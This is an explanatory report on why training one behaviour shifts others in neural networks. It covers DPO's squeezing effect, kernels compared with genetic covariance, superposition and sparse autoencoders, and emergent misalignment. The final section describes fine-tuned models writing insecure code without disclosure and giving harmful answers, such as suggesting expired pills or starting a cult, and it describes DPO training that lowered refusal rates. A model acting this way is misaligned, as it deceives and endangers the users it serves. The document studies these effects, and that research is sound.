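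### How lowering one answer raises others

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, increasing the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

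A training step that lowers the probability of one answer can also lower the probabilities of others. For example, a model might choose between four answers with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a training step might penalise the last. The gradient lowers that answer's score and raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. If the step size is 1 and the scores can move independently, the new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The top answer gains about eight percentage points, of which less than one comes from the penalised answer and the rest from the two in the middle.

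Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that penalising an answer makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other answers more likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger when the penalised answer was already improbable. In their DPO experiments, every answer they tracked eventually lost probability, including the preferred ones. To see where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen only from −130 to −90.

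Fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO reduced the squeezing effect, because DPO then no longer had to push down improbable answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had preferred them slightly less than half the time. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* offers a further explanation of squeezing, in which errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

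In the four-answer example, each answer has its own adjustable score, so no weights are shared. The side effect arises only because the probabilities must add up to one. A side effect of training is therefore not always the counterpart of pleiotropy. Before attributing a change to shared weights, researchers also have to rule out competition between answers for probability.

The model's internal representations can also determine which answer becomes more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train three small or medium-sized models on one question at a time, each with a one-word answer. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs.

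Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also raise the score of "Yes". The model scores each token by taking the inner product of its current activations with a list of numbers for that token. In an invented example, the lists are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". The training moves the activations along the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never", which is (0.5, −1). If they move by exactly this amount, the score of "Never" falls by 1.75 and the score of "No" by 0.5, which widens the gap as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and most of that shared part cancels in the subtraction, so what remains can point towards an answer with the opposite meaning.

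The same problem can affect safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although nothing in the loss favoured compliance with those requests. Their theory makes the considerable simplification that training can adjust activations directly, but it gave them a measure of how similarly the model represents the two answers in each training pair. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented the drop, which is better evidence for their explanation than the drop alone.

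### The kernel and the G matrix

The first-order formula has nearly the same form as the breeder's equation, Δz = Gβ. Both multiply a pressure for change by a matrix that distributes its effect across several outcomes.

| Part of the equation | Selective breeding | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Change in each trait's average over one generation | Change in each output over one step |
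| Pressure | Selection gradient, β | Minus the change in loss per unit change in each output |
| Table that spreads the pressure | Genetic variances and covariances, G | Neural tangent kernel, K |
| Direct response | Genetic variance of a trait | Kernel of an input with itself |
| Side effect | Genetic covariance of two traits | Kernel between two inputs |
| Size of step | No separate term | Learning rate, η |

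The kernel also has a more exact connection to pleiotropy. If many copies of a network each receive small, independent random changes to every weight, the covariance of two outputs across the copies is, to first order, the kernel multiplied by the variance of the changes. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), changes with a variance of 1 give each output a variance of 1 and the two outputs a covariance of 0.6, just like the two traits in the earlier breeding example. Toussaint's *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search* defines pleiotropy in much the same way, as independent variation in genes that becomes correlated variation in traits.

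Each entry in the kernel relates only two inputs, but a disposition covers many, so a researcher comparing dispositions could score each one over a large set of prompts, for example by the average log-probability of refusing harmful requests. The inner product of the gradients of two such scores would be the closest counterpart to the genetic covariance of two traits.

G mixes pleiotropy with linkage, but the kernel for a given set of weights contains no linkage between examples. If a training set shows a skill and a bad habit together, the habit enters the formula as a separate pressure, because the training program adds up the effects of every example in the batch. In principle, this makes it easier to tell correlated data from shared weights than to tell linkage from pleiotropy. The separation is incomplete because earlier data shaped the current weights. If two behaviours often appeared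 together in that data, the network may have learned to produce them with the same weights.

### Where evolution and gradient descent differ

Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection then changes how common they are in a population. Gradient descent usually works on a single network and uses the loss to calculate which way to move each weight. The breeder's equation and the first-order formula look alike because both describe small responses, but the processes that produce those responses are different.

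This difference affects which side effects last. A gradient step follows the gradient of the combined loss on its batch, so it already reflects its effects on every example in the batch. In the two-weight model, suppose the correct output is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8). Training on the first input alone ends at weights (1, 0), which leaves the second output at 0.6. Training on both ends at weights (1, −0.75), which gives both correct outputs. The kernel between the inputs is 0.6 throughout, so a large kernel does not make a side effect permanent.

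Nothing corrects the side effect outside the training data. A wild animal's survival depends on many traits, so a mutation that harms any important one is less likely to spread. But a network's training loss need not rise when the network gets worse at something that no training example tests. Training is more like selective breeding than natural evolution here, because a farmer who breeds only for milk yield may not notice a weakness that would kill the animal in the wild.

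A gradient step also changes nearly all the weights at once, whereas a mutation usually changes one place in the genome. In an online forum discussion about AI risk, one participant argued that this lets training build complicated procedures whose parts are useless on their own, which would be hard for evolution. Another replied that a single mutation can have many effects over an animal's lifetime, and that gradient descent, like evolution, requires an immediate benefit, at an even finer scale. A further reply said that most genetic effects, at least in organisms such as plants and animals, are modular, and that adding two genes' separate effects usually gives the best prediction of their combined effect.

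The last argument combines claims about additivity and modularity, but additivity is not evidence of modularity, because effects can add up even when each gene affects dozens of traits. Additivity also does not distinguish genes from weights, because the effects of changing different weights add up to first order. The surveys Zhang compiled are better evidence for modular genes, because a typical gene affected only a few of the measured traits, though Paaby and Rockman's objections to those surveys apply here too.

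Genes might be more modular if evolution shapes pleiotropy itself, a proposal by the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg that Toussaint discusses. On this view, traits that work together, such as the cornea and the light-sensitive cells of the eye, would come to vary together, while traits with separate functions would become more independent and so easier to improve separately. Training might also favour some separation between skills, since a network needs many of them at once to fit its data. But that pressure would apply only to behaviours in the data, so it gives no reason to expect training to separate a skill from a disposition it never tests.

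Comparing one mutation with one gradient step may also be misleading. A step changes billions of weights, so it is bound to affect more behaviours than a change to one weight would. A fairer comparison would be between a mutation and a change to a single weight, or between a gradient step and a generation of selection, which can alter the frequencies of thousands of gene variants. The forum participants did not settle which comparison they meant.

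The kernel also changes as the network learns. In the mathematical theory it can stay fixed, but under conditions that real training does not meet. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates Jacot and colleagues' result that the kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the theory's other assumptions, which include an infinitely small learning rate and weights that barely move from their starting values.

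Ren's digit experiments suggest that the kernel's ranking may often be more stable than its size. After a disorderly start of about 30 passes through the data, the size still changed considerably, but the digits that training on a 4 affected most remained much the same. If large models behave similarly, a kernel measured early in a run could show which behaviours are most likely to change, but not how much they will have changed by the end. Breeders face a similar problem, because G matrices also change over generations.

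Ren's analysis also assumes the plain gradient step. Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over part of the previous steps. Because some weights then count for more than others, two outputs can influence each other more or less than the ordinary kernel predicts.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects evolutionary analogies for AI more generally. He argues that evolution shapes brains that then learn from scratch within each lifetime, while developers train a model's behaviour directly. He mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. He holds that an analogy is worthless for forecasting unless the mechanism behind it also operates in AI. This objection doesn't undermine the comparison between the kernel and G,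 because one can derive the first-order formula for a network without biology.

Pope also argues that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances, and he sees this as a reason for optimism. The formula supports him if "similar" means that the kernel is large, but people may judge similarity differently. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all the answers written by ChatGPT as very similar to one another, regardless of their meaning.

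## How superposition makes unrelated features overlap

Training on one question can change the answer to a seemingly unrelated one if the network represents the two with overlapping patterns of activation. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or of the intended output that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the network's activations. In a layer with three activations, a feature might have the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If it is present with strength 2, it adds (1.2, 0, 1.6) to the activations. The layer's activations are the sum of such contributions from all its features. A later layer can read the feature by taking the inner product of the activations with the feature's direction. For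 this feature's contribution alone, that gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, are the best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds that networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

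A layer with m activations has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The readout of one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, an effect called interference. For directions of length one, interference is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

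Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single activation. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network could store only one feature and always treat the other as absent, with an average squared error of p. It could also store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that the sign of the activation shows which is present. This fails only when both are present and cancel, which gives an average squared error of 2p². If p is 0.05, sharing the activation reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. If p is above 0.5, storing only one feature gives a lower error.

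### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether gradient descent finds such arrangements. Their artificial inputs were lists of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into a smaller number of activations, h, and then reconstruct it:

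h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the weight table W are the feature directions. The second line takes the inner product of h with each direction and adds an adjustable number called a bias, b. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the squared error of each feature's reconstruction, multiplied by the feature's importance and added up over all the features:

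loss = Σ importanceᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, a network with n activations does best by representing the n most important features at right angles and discarding the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the network can keep more features when they are sparser. Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features of differing importance and two activations. It kept only the two most important features when the features were never zero. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

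Important features were the last to share their dimensions as sparsity rose. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly finds that many features in its toy model receive either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance to the loss. Overlap may therefore most affect the features that matter little to the training loss, but those features can still matter to users.

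### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon's five directions are 72° apart, so each feature has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The table shows the readouts when feature 1 is present with strength 1 and the rest are absent.

| Feature | Inner product | After ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, bias −0.309 | Longer directions, bias −0.447 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
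| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without adding error. The positive interference with the two neighbours remains and gives a squared error of 0.191. A bias of −0.309 removes this interference too, but it also weakens feature 1, leaving a squared error of 0.095. In the last column, the squared length of each direction rises from 1 to 1.447, which compensates for a larger negative bias.

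Even the last arrangement has a drawback, because the bias also suppresses weak features. A feature with strength 0.5 produces a readout of only 0.28, and one with strength below 0.309 produces a readout of zero. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks end up with a compromise, in which biases are slightly negative and directions are a little longer than one.

The arrangement fails badly when two features that are not neighbours occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, and all directions have length one, each reduces the other's inner product to 0.191. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618. With the settings in the last column, the network outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present. Only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features when each feature is present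 5% of the time, but this rises to 81% when each is present half the time.

A negative bias suppresses interference without removing the overlap. If later training raised the bias of feature 2 from −0.447 to −0.3, feature 1 would begin to produce a readout of 0.147 for feature 2, although the directions had not moved. Many small effects can also add up to more than the bias can suppress. Elhage and colleagues made deliberate changes to the inputs of their toy models, each at most a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the models became over three times as vulnerable to these changes. Shi and colleagues report that attacks of this kind on synthetic classifiers studied by Stevinson and colleagues failed in all 1,000 attempts once each class had its own dimension.

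### Overlap in wide networks

No arrangement can avoid overlap once features outnumber dimensions. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared cosines must add up to at least

d × (d − m) / m

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For five directions in two dimensions the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches exactly. When d is much larger than m, the minimum works out at an average squared cosine of about 1/m for each pair.

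Two random directions in a space with m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m, which is also why mutations in Fisher's model mostly miss the best point. The language model Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer for every token, so two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, and are within a degree of a right angle.

Each overlap is tiny, but there can be many of them. If 100 other features with random directions are present at strength 1, their combined interference with a given readout is typically about 0.16, ten times that of a single feature. Some pairs of random directions also overlap more than others. Among a million random features in Llama-3-8B, a given feature would have a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05 with roughly 1,400 others.

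Some indirect evidence suggests that the rule matters in real language models. In work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argue that if overlap of this size limits a model's performance, loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. Across open-weight models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. However, they treated each token as a feature and examined overlap only in the weights that produce the final output, so the result does not show how features overlap in the middle of the network.

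Geometry forces a certain total amount of overlap on any network with more features than dimensions, much as it forced the spandrels on St Mark's. But which features overlap depends on chance and on the training data.

### Accidental and meaningful overlap

Some features overlap only because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. Others have similar directions because they often occur together. Elhage and colleagues compared features that always occurred together with features that never did. Their networks placed the first kind at right angles when there were enough dimensions, side by side when there were fewer, and in a single direction when there were fewer still. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, because the interference was then negative and the ReLU could remove it.

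In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. Each training example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of these words appeared in them. They then trained a network to compress and reconstruct these records, using the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues.

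With 200 activations, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters became weaker with 800 activations, but reappeared when training included weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the length of the directions. Storing words separately and filtering out the interference takes about one unit of squared length per word, while exploiting correlations between words takes only about one unit per dimension.

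Interference can be constructive for features that occur together. Suppose two features always appear together in the training data and share one direction of length 0.707. When both are present, each adds 0.5 to its own readout and 0.5 to the other's, so both readouts are correctly 1. If only one appears, both readouts are 0.5, and the network responds as though each feature were half present. Sharing a direction saves room, but the readouts are correct only as long as the features keep appearing together.

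Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect with "Beatles", which their network could hardly reconstruct when it was the only word in the record. In 81% of real examples containing the word, constructive interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction, presumably because some of them were also connected with the band. The negative bias and the ReLU filtered out interference that would have added "Beatles" to similar passages that did not mention it.

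The months of the year formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. "Christmas" lay near December, so December helped to reconstruct it, while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. A readout without a ReLU explained 98% of the months' variation, even though no two months were at right angles. But in a network with 800 activations, only the 522 most frequent words could be recovered reasonably well without a nonlinear readout, while another 4,073 needed one.

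These results suggest how linkage in earlier training data could become something like pleiotropy, because properties that merely appeared together can end up with similar directions. Prieto and colleagues caution that their network is deliberately simple and does not capture everything about the representations in language models.

Retraining a network from a different random start should help distinguish accidental overlaps from those caused by the data, because the accidental ones would mostly change and the others would return. Stevinson and colleagues' results support this. Attacks designed for one classifier worked on a separately trained one only 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement of directions open, but up to 98% of the time when correlations in the inputs constrained it. An overlap that returns may still not be meaningful, because features that never occur together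 may be assigned opposite directions every time. Researchers should therefore also check how often the features appear together in the data.

Similar activations can also arise for reasons other than correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned something close to a map, in which neighbouring cities had similar activations because the task required their positions. A simple readout fitted to some cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of others. Keeping only the coordinates in the network's representation of each city lowered the network's accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

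### Neurons that respond to several features

A neuron is a single activation in a layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as those that respond to many unrelated features, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. One explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so cannot give each feature its own neuron.

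Shi and colleagues describe evidence from Pythia, a family of language models in which Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons distinguished one compound almost perfectly from the other phrases. One would expect this if several neurons represented the compound jointly, but the experiment did not show that the model had more features than neurons. Other neurons seemed more specialised. Disabling a neuron that responded to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

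A neuron can be polysemantic even when the features it responds to don't overlap. For example, the feature directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) involve the same two neurons, but they are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed that several features may, by chance, start out with their strongest connections to the same neuron. Training that favours sparse activity, or adds noise, can then preserve this overlap. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises their mathematical result that a constant fraction of features can collide in this way even when neurons outnumber features. As a simplified example, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 63% would share a neuron with another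 feature. With 10,000 neurons, nearly 10% still would.

If this incidental account is right, some polysemanticity is avoidable. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting training with negative biases produced more neurons that responded to a single feature. This also improved performance in models with more neurons than features, and it made even some models with fewer neurons than features more specialised without increasing the loss. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from random initialisation.

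### What sparse autoencoders can recover

In the toy model, the feature directions are the columns of W. In a language model, researchers know neither the features nor their directions, so they have to estimate both. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Given a layer's activations h, it computes

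z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The list z is much longer than h, and its entries are called latents. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations by multiplying each active latent's direction, which is a column of D, by the latent's strength, then adding up the results and a constant, c. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the total strength of the latents, so most of them stay at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

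Shi and colleagues report that one autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Both numbers depend on the method and do not show how many features the model has. The autoencoders for that model explained at least 65% of the variation in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which take up two dimensions. An autoencoder built from single directions can only approximate a circle by combining several latents. Replacing the circular part of the activations changed the models' answers to questions about dates much as replacing the whole layer did. It is still unclear whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or, as in Prieto and colleagues'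 network, several correlated features, each with its own direction.

Convincing descriptions of latents are weaker evidence than they seem. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in a language model. People found a common pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which part of the network stayed at its random starting values. On a test that used five latents to detect a concept, they scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A high score on such tests therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's features. Trained directions differ more clearly from random ones in tests where researchers change a few latents and observe the effect on a specific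 task.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the directions an autoencoder recovers. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. Using one latent for both properties incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two, and the reconstruction can be just as good. In a simplified version of this case, the model's directions for "begins with S" and "is the word short" are at right angles, but the autoencoder's second direction becomes the sum of the two. The recovered directions then have a cosine of 0.71 instead of 0.

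The measured closeness of two features may come from the autoencoder, in which case it may not explain a side effect of training. Retraining the autoencoder might not reveal the mistake, since the same penalty would favour it each time. A more informative test is to change the activations along one feature's direction and see whether the behaviour associated with the other feature changes too.

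## Why narrow harmful fine-tuning spreads to other behaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a narrow training set changing a model's behaviour broadly. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code. Nothing in the training data required those answers, and control experiments link them to the fine-tuning, so the main dispute is about the mechanism. One proposal is that the features for insecure code and harmful speech overlap. Another is that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining, its original training on a very large amount of text.

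### The insecure-code experiments

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no comment on it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests held back from training.

They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They also used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, when a user said they were bored, the fine-tuned model suggested looking in the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy.

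Three control groups help to show what caused this. The first trained on secure code, and the second on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three became misaligned in the way the models trained on insecure code did. Betley, Tan and colleagues compared ten training runs on insecure code with six for each control, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

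The third control is the most informative because it used the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. An assistant that slips flaws into code without saying so seems malicious, but one that supplies flawed code for a class does not. The second control shows that emergent misalignment differs from a general loss of safety training. Models in that control complied with harmful requests, while the insecure-code models usually still refused them.

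Safety training is not necessary for the effect either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba Cloud that had received only pretraining, also became misaligned after training on insecure code. This test was harder to interpret because the model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to present their questions as part of a web application. One answer was a script that displayed "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a misaligned reply.

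### How much the rate varies

The rate depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1, the most recent model they tested. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 17% and 35% in four smaller open models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

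The format of the question also affects misalignment. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to answer as Python code, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had shown no effect with the plain questions. They also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, but the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same format as the training data.

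The choice of questions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and used a model to score the fine-tuned model's answers for harmlessness out of 100. The average was about 68 on ordinary user questions, 48 on a set based on the original eight questions, and 22 on prompts from a harmfulness benchmark.

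Definitions of misalignment also differ. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter standard than Betley and colleagues. It counted an answer that expressed a desire for more power as misaligned only if the answer was also malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, because each depends on the model, training data, questions and grading.

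### Gradient spillover

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread to superposition, which may place the direction for insecure code close to directions for harmful behaviour.

Their derivation has two steps. Fine-tuning on insecure code encourages the model to move its activations, h, along the direction for insecure code:

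Δh ≈ α × d_insecure

Here α is the size of the push. The readout of another feature, j, then changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ α × (dⱼ · d_insecure)

Training that strengthens one feature can also strengthen untargeted features whose directions partly overlap with it, which Minegishi and colleagues call gradient spillover. For example, if the feature directions have length one and training pushes by 1 along the targeted direction, a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the targeted one rises by 0.2.

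This shows which features rise when activations move towards insecure code, but not why they should move that way when a user says they are bored. The first-order formula for gradient steps suggests an answer. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx from its input x, and a training step on prompt a produces the gradient g with respect to h. The resulting change in W alters the layer's activations on another prompt, b, by

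Δh(b) = −η × g × (xₐ · x_b)

The harmful feature therefore rises on the new prompt only if its direction overlaps enough with the direction of the push, and the layer's input for the new prompt overlaps enough with its input for the training prompt. Minegishi and colleagues measured only the overlap between the two directions.

### How close the features are

To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for five open models. To find latents associated with insecure code, they first labelled insecure examples 1 and secure examples 0, added a request to classify the code as secure or insecure, and recorded the latents' activity at the last token. They kept the 100 latents whose activity correlated most strongly with the insecure label, and chose latents for secure code in a similar way.

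To find toxic latents, they compared texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 to texts scoring at most 0.1, and again kept the top 100 latents. The insecure latents in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, favoured tokens such as "AccessFile" and "sendFile", and the toxic ones mostly favoured swear words.

The researchers then compared the directions of the two groups and reported the average of the maximum cosines. Presumably, they found the closest toxic latent for each insecure latent and averaged those 100 cosines. The table shows the results and the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on each kind of code. None of the original models gave misaligned answers.

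| Model | Insecure–toxic cosine | Secure–toxic cosine | Estimate for random directions | Misaligned after insecure code | Misaligned after secure code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 81 | 11 |

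The estimates for random directions are this report's own calculations, included for comparison. A random cosine is usually about 1/√m in size, where m is the number of activations per token at each layer, and the largest of 100 is typically about 2.5 times that. In Gemma-2 2B, m is 2,304, so the estimate is 2.5/48, or 0.052.

By this standard, the secure latents in Gemma-2 2B are no closer to the toxic latents than chance, while the insecure latents are about four times as close. The difference between the two kinds of code is therefore real. But 0.209 is not necessarily a large overlap, because it describes only the closest toxic latent in each case, and most of the others must be further away.

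### Where the geometric explanation falls short

Across the five models, those with closer features did not tend to give more misaligned answers. The correlation between the insecure–toxic cosine and the number of misaligned answers is only about 0.03. Llama has by far the highest cosine, 0.303, but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss gave 81 with a cosine of 0.168.

Minegishi and colleagues emphasise the Gemma family, where the two do fall together. But there are only three Gemma models, and they differ in size. Larger models have more dimensions, which lowers the cosine expected by chance. In all three models, the closeness is roughly four times the random estimate.

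The poor match between families may be partly due to differences in the autoencoders' size and training, which make their cosines not strictly comparable. The same fine-tuning may also push one model further than another. Comparing datasets within one model avoids these problems. In Gemma-2 2B, the cosine with toxic latents was 0.209 for insecure code (97 misaligned answers), 0.254 for incorrect health advice (297), 0.270 for career advice (419) and 0.280 for legal advice (347). These results fit the theory much better, but they cover only four datasets. The advice datasets also resemble the test questions more closely than the code does, and Betley and colleagues found that such resemblance raises the rate of misaligned answers.

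The measured overlap also can't explain the effect of secure code. Fine-tuning on it made Gemma-2 2B give 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as insecure code did, although the secure-code latents were no closer to the toxic latents than random directions were. Something else, perhaps forgetting, must have caused those answers.

The two lists of latents might also overlap, but Minegishi and colleagues do not report whether they do. A latent on both lists would have a cosine of 1 with itself, which would raise the average. If all the other cosines were at the random level, about 17 shared latents out of 100 would produce the 0.209 for Gemma-2 2B, and about 27 would produce the 0.303 for Llama.

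The insecure and toxic lists may share some latents because of how the researchers chose them. A latent for "something is wrong with this text" could correlate with both the insecure and the toxic label, but hardly with the secure one. If such latents explain the result, training on insecure code strengthens a harmful feature directly, not through spillover between separate directions. That would still be a shared mechanism, and it would be more like a pleiotropic gene than two overlapping features would be. Recalculating the cosines without the shared latents would settle whether they explain the result.

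It is also unclear how well the toxic latents represent emergent misalignment, because they mostly promote swearing and many misaligned answers contain none. For example, one fine-tuned Gemma model said that as ruler it would abolish taxes and start a cult.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. During training, the activations of Gemma-2 2B moved towards the insecure latents as the number of misaligned answers rose, but this would happen under almost any explanation of the misalignment. Nobody had changed the angle between two features to see whether misalignment changed too. The researchers suggest that the features for insecure code and abusive language may lie close together because both appear in informal online forums, but they did not check this in the training text.

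### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also tried to use the geometry to reduce misalignment. They mixed secure and insecure examples, then removed the half for which the model's activations were closest to the toxic directions. They compared this with removing a random half and with filtering by another language model's ratings of how dangerous each example was. The table shows the results for Gemma-2 2B. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts insecure code, so lower values mean it learned the code better.

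| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Model judge's filter | 59 | 1.820 |
| Geometric filter | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter reduced misaligned answers by 34.5%, while random removal hardly helped. In Gemma-2 9B, the filter reduced them from 62 to 27, and random removal reduced them to 53. The activations evidently contain information about which examples cause misaligned answers.

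The advantage over the judge's filter was only two answers, too few to mean much. The judge's prompt was also poorly suited to this purpose. It listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and included instructions to ignore code that was merely buggy.

The geometric filter could have succeeded just by removing insecure examples, whatever their geometry. Training on secure code alone gave 56 misaligned answers in the same model, so a perfect detector of insecure code would do about as well as the filter. But the perplexity figures are evidence against this explanation, because the filtered model still predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half of the data. The filter may instead have removed the most harmful examples and kept many other insecure ones.

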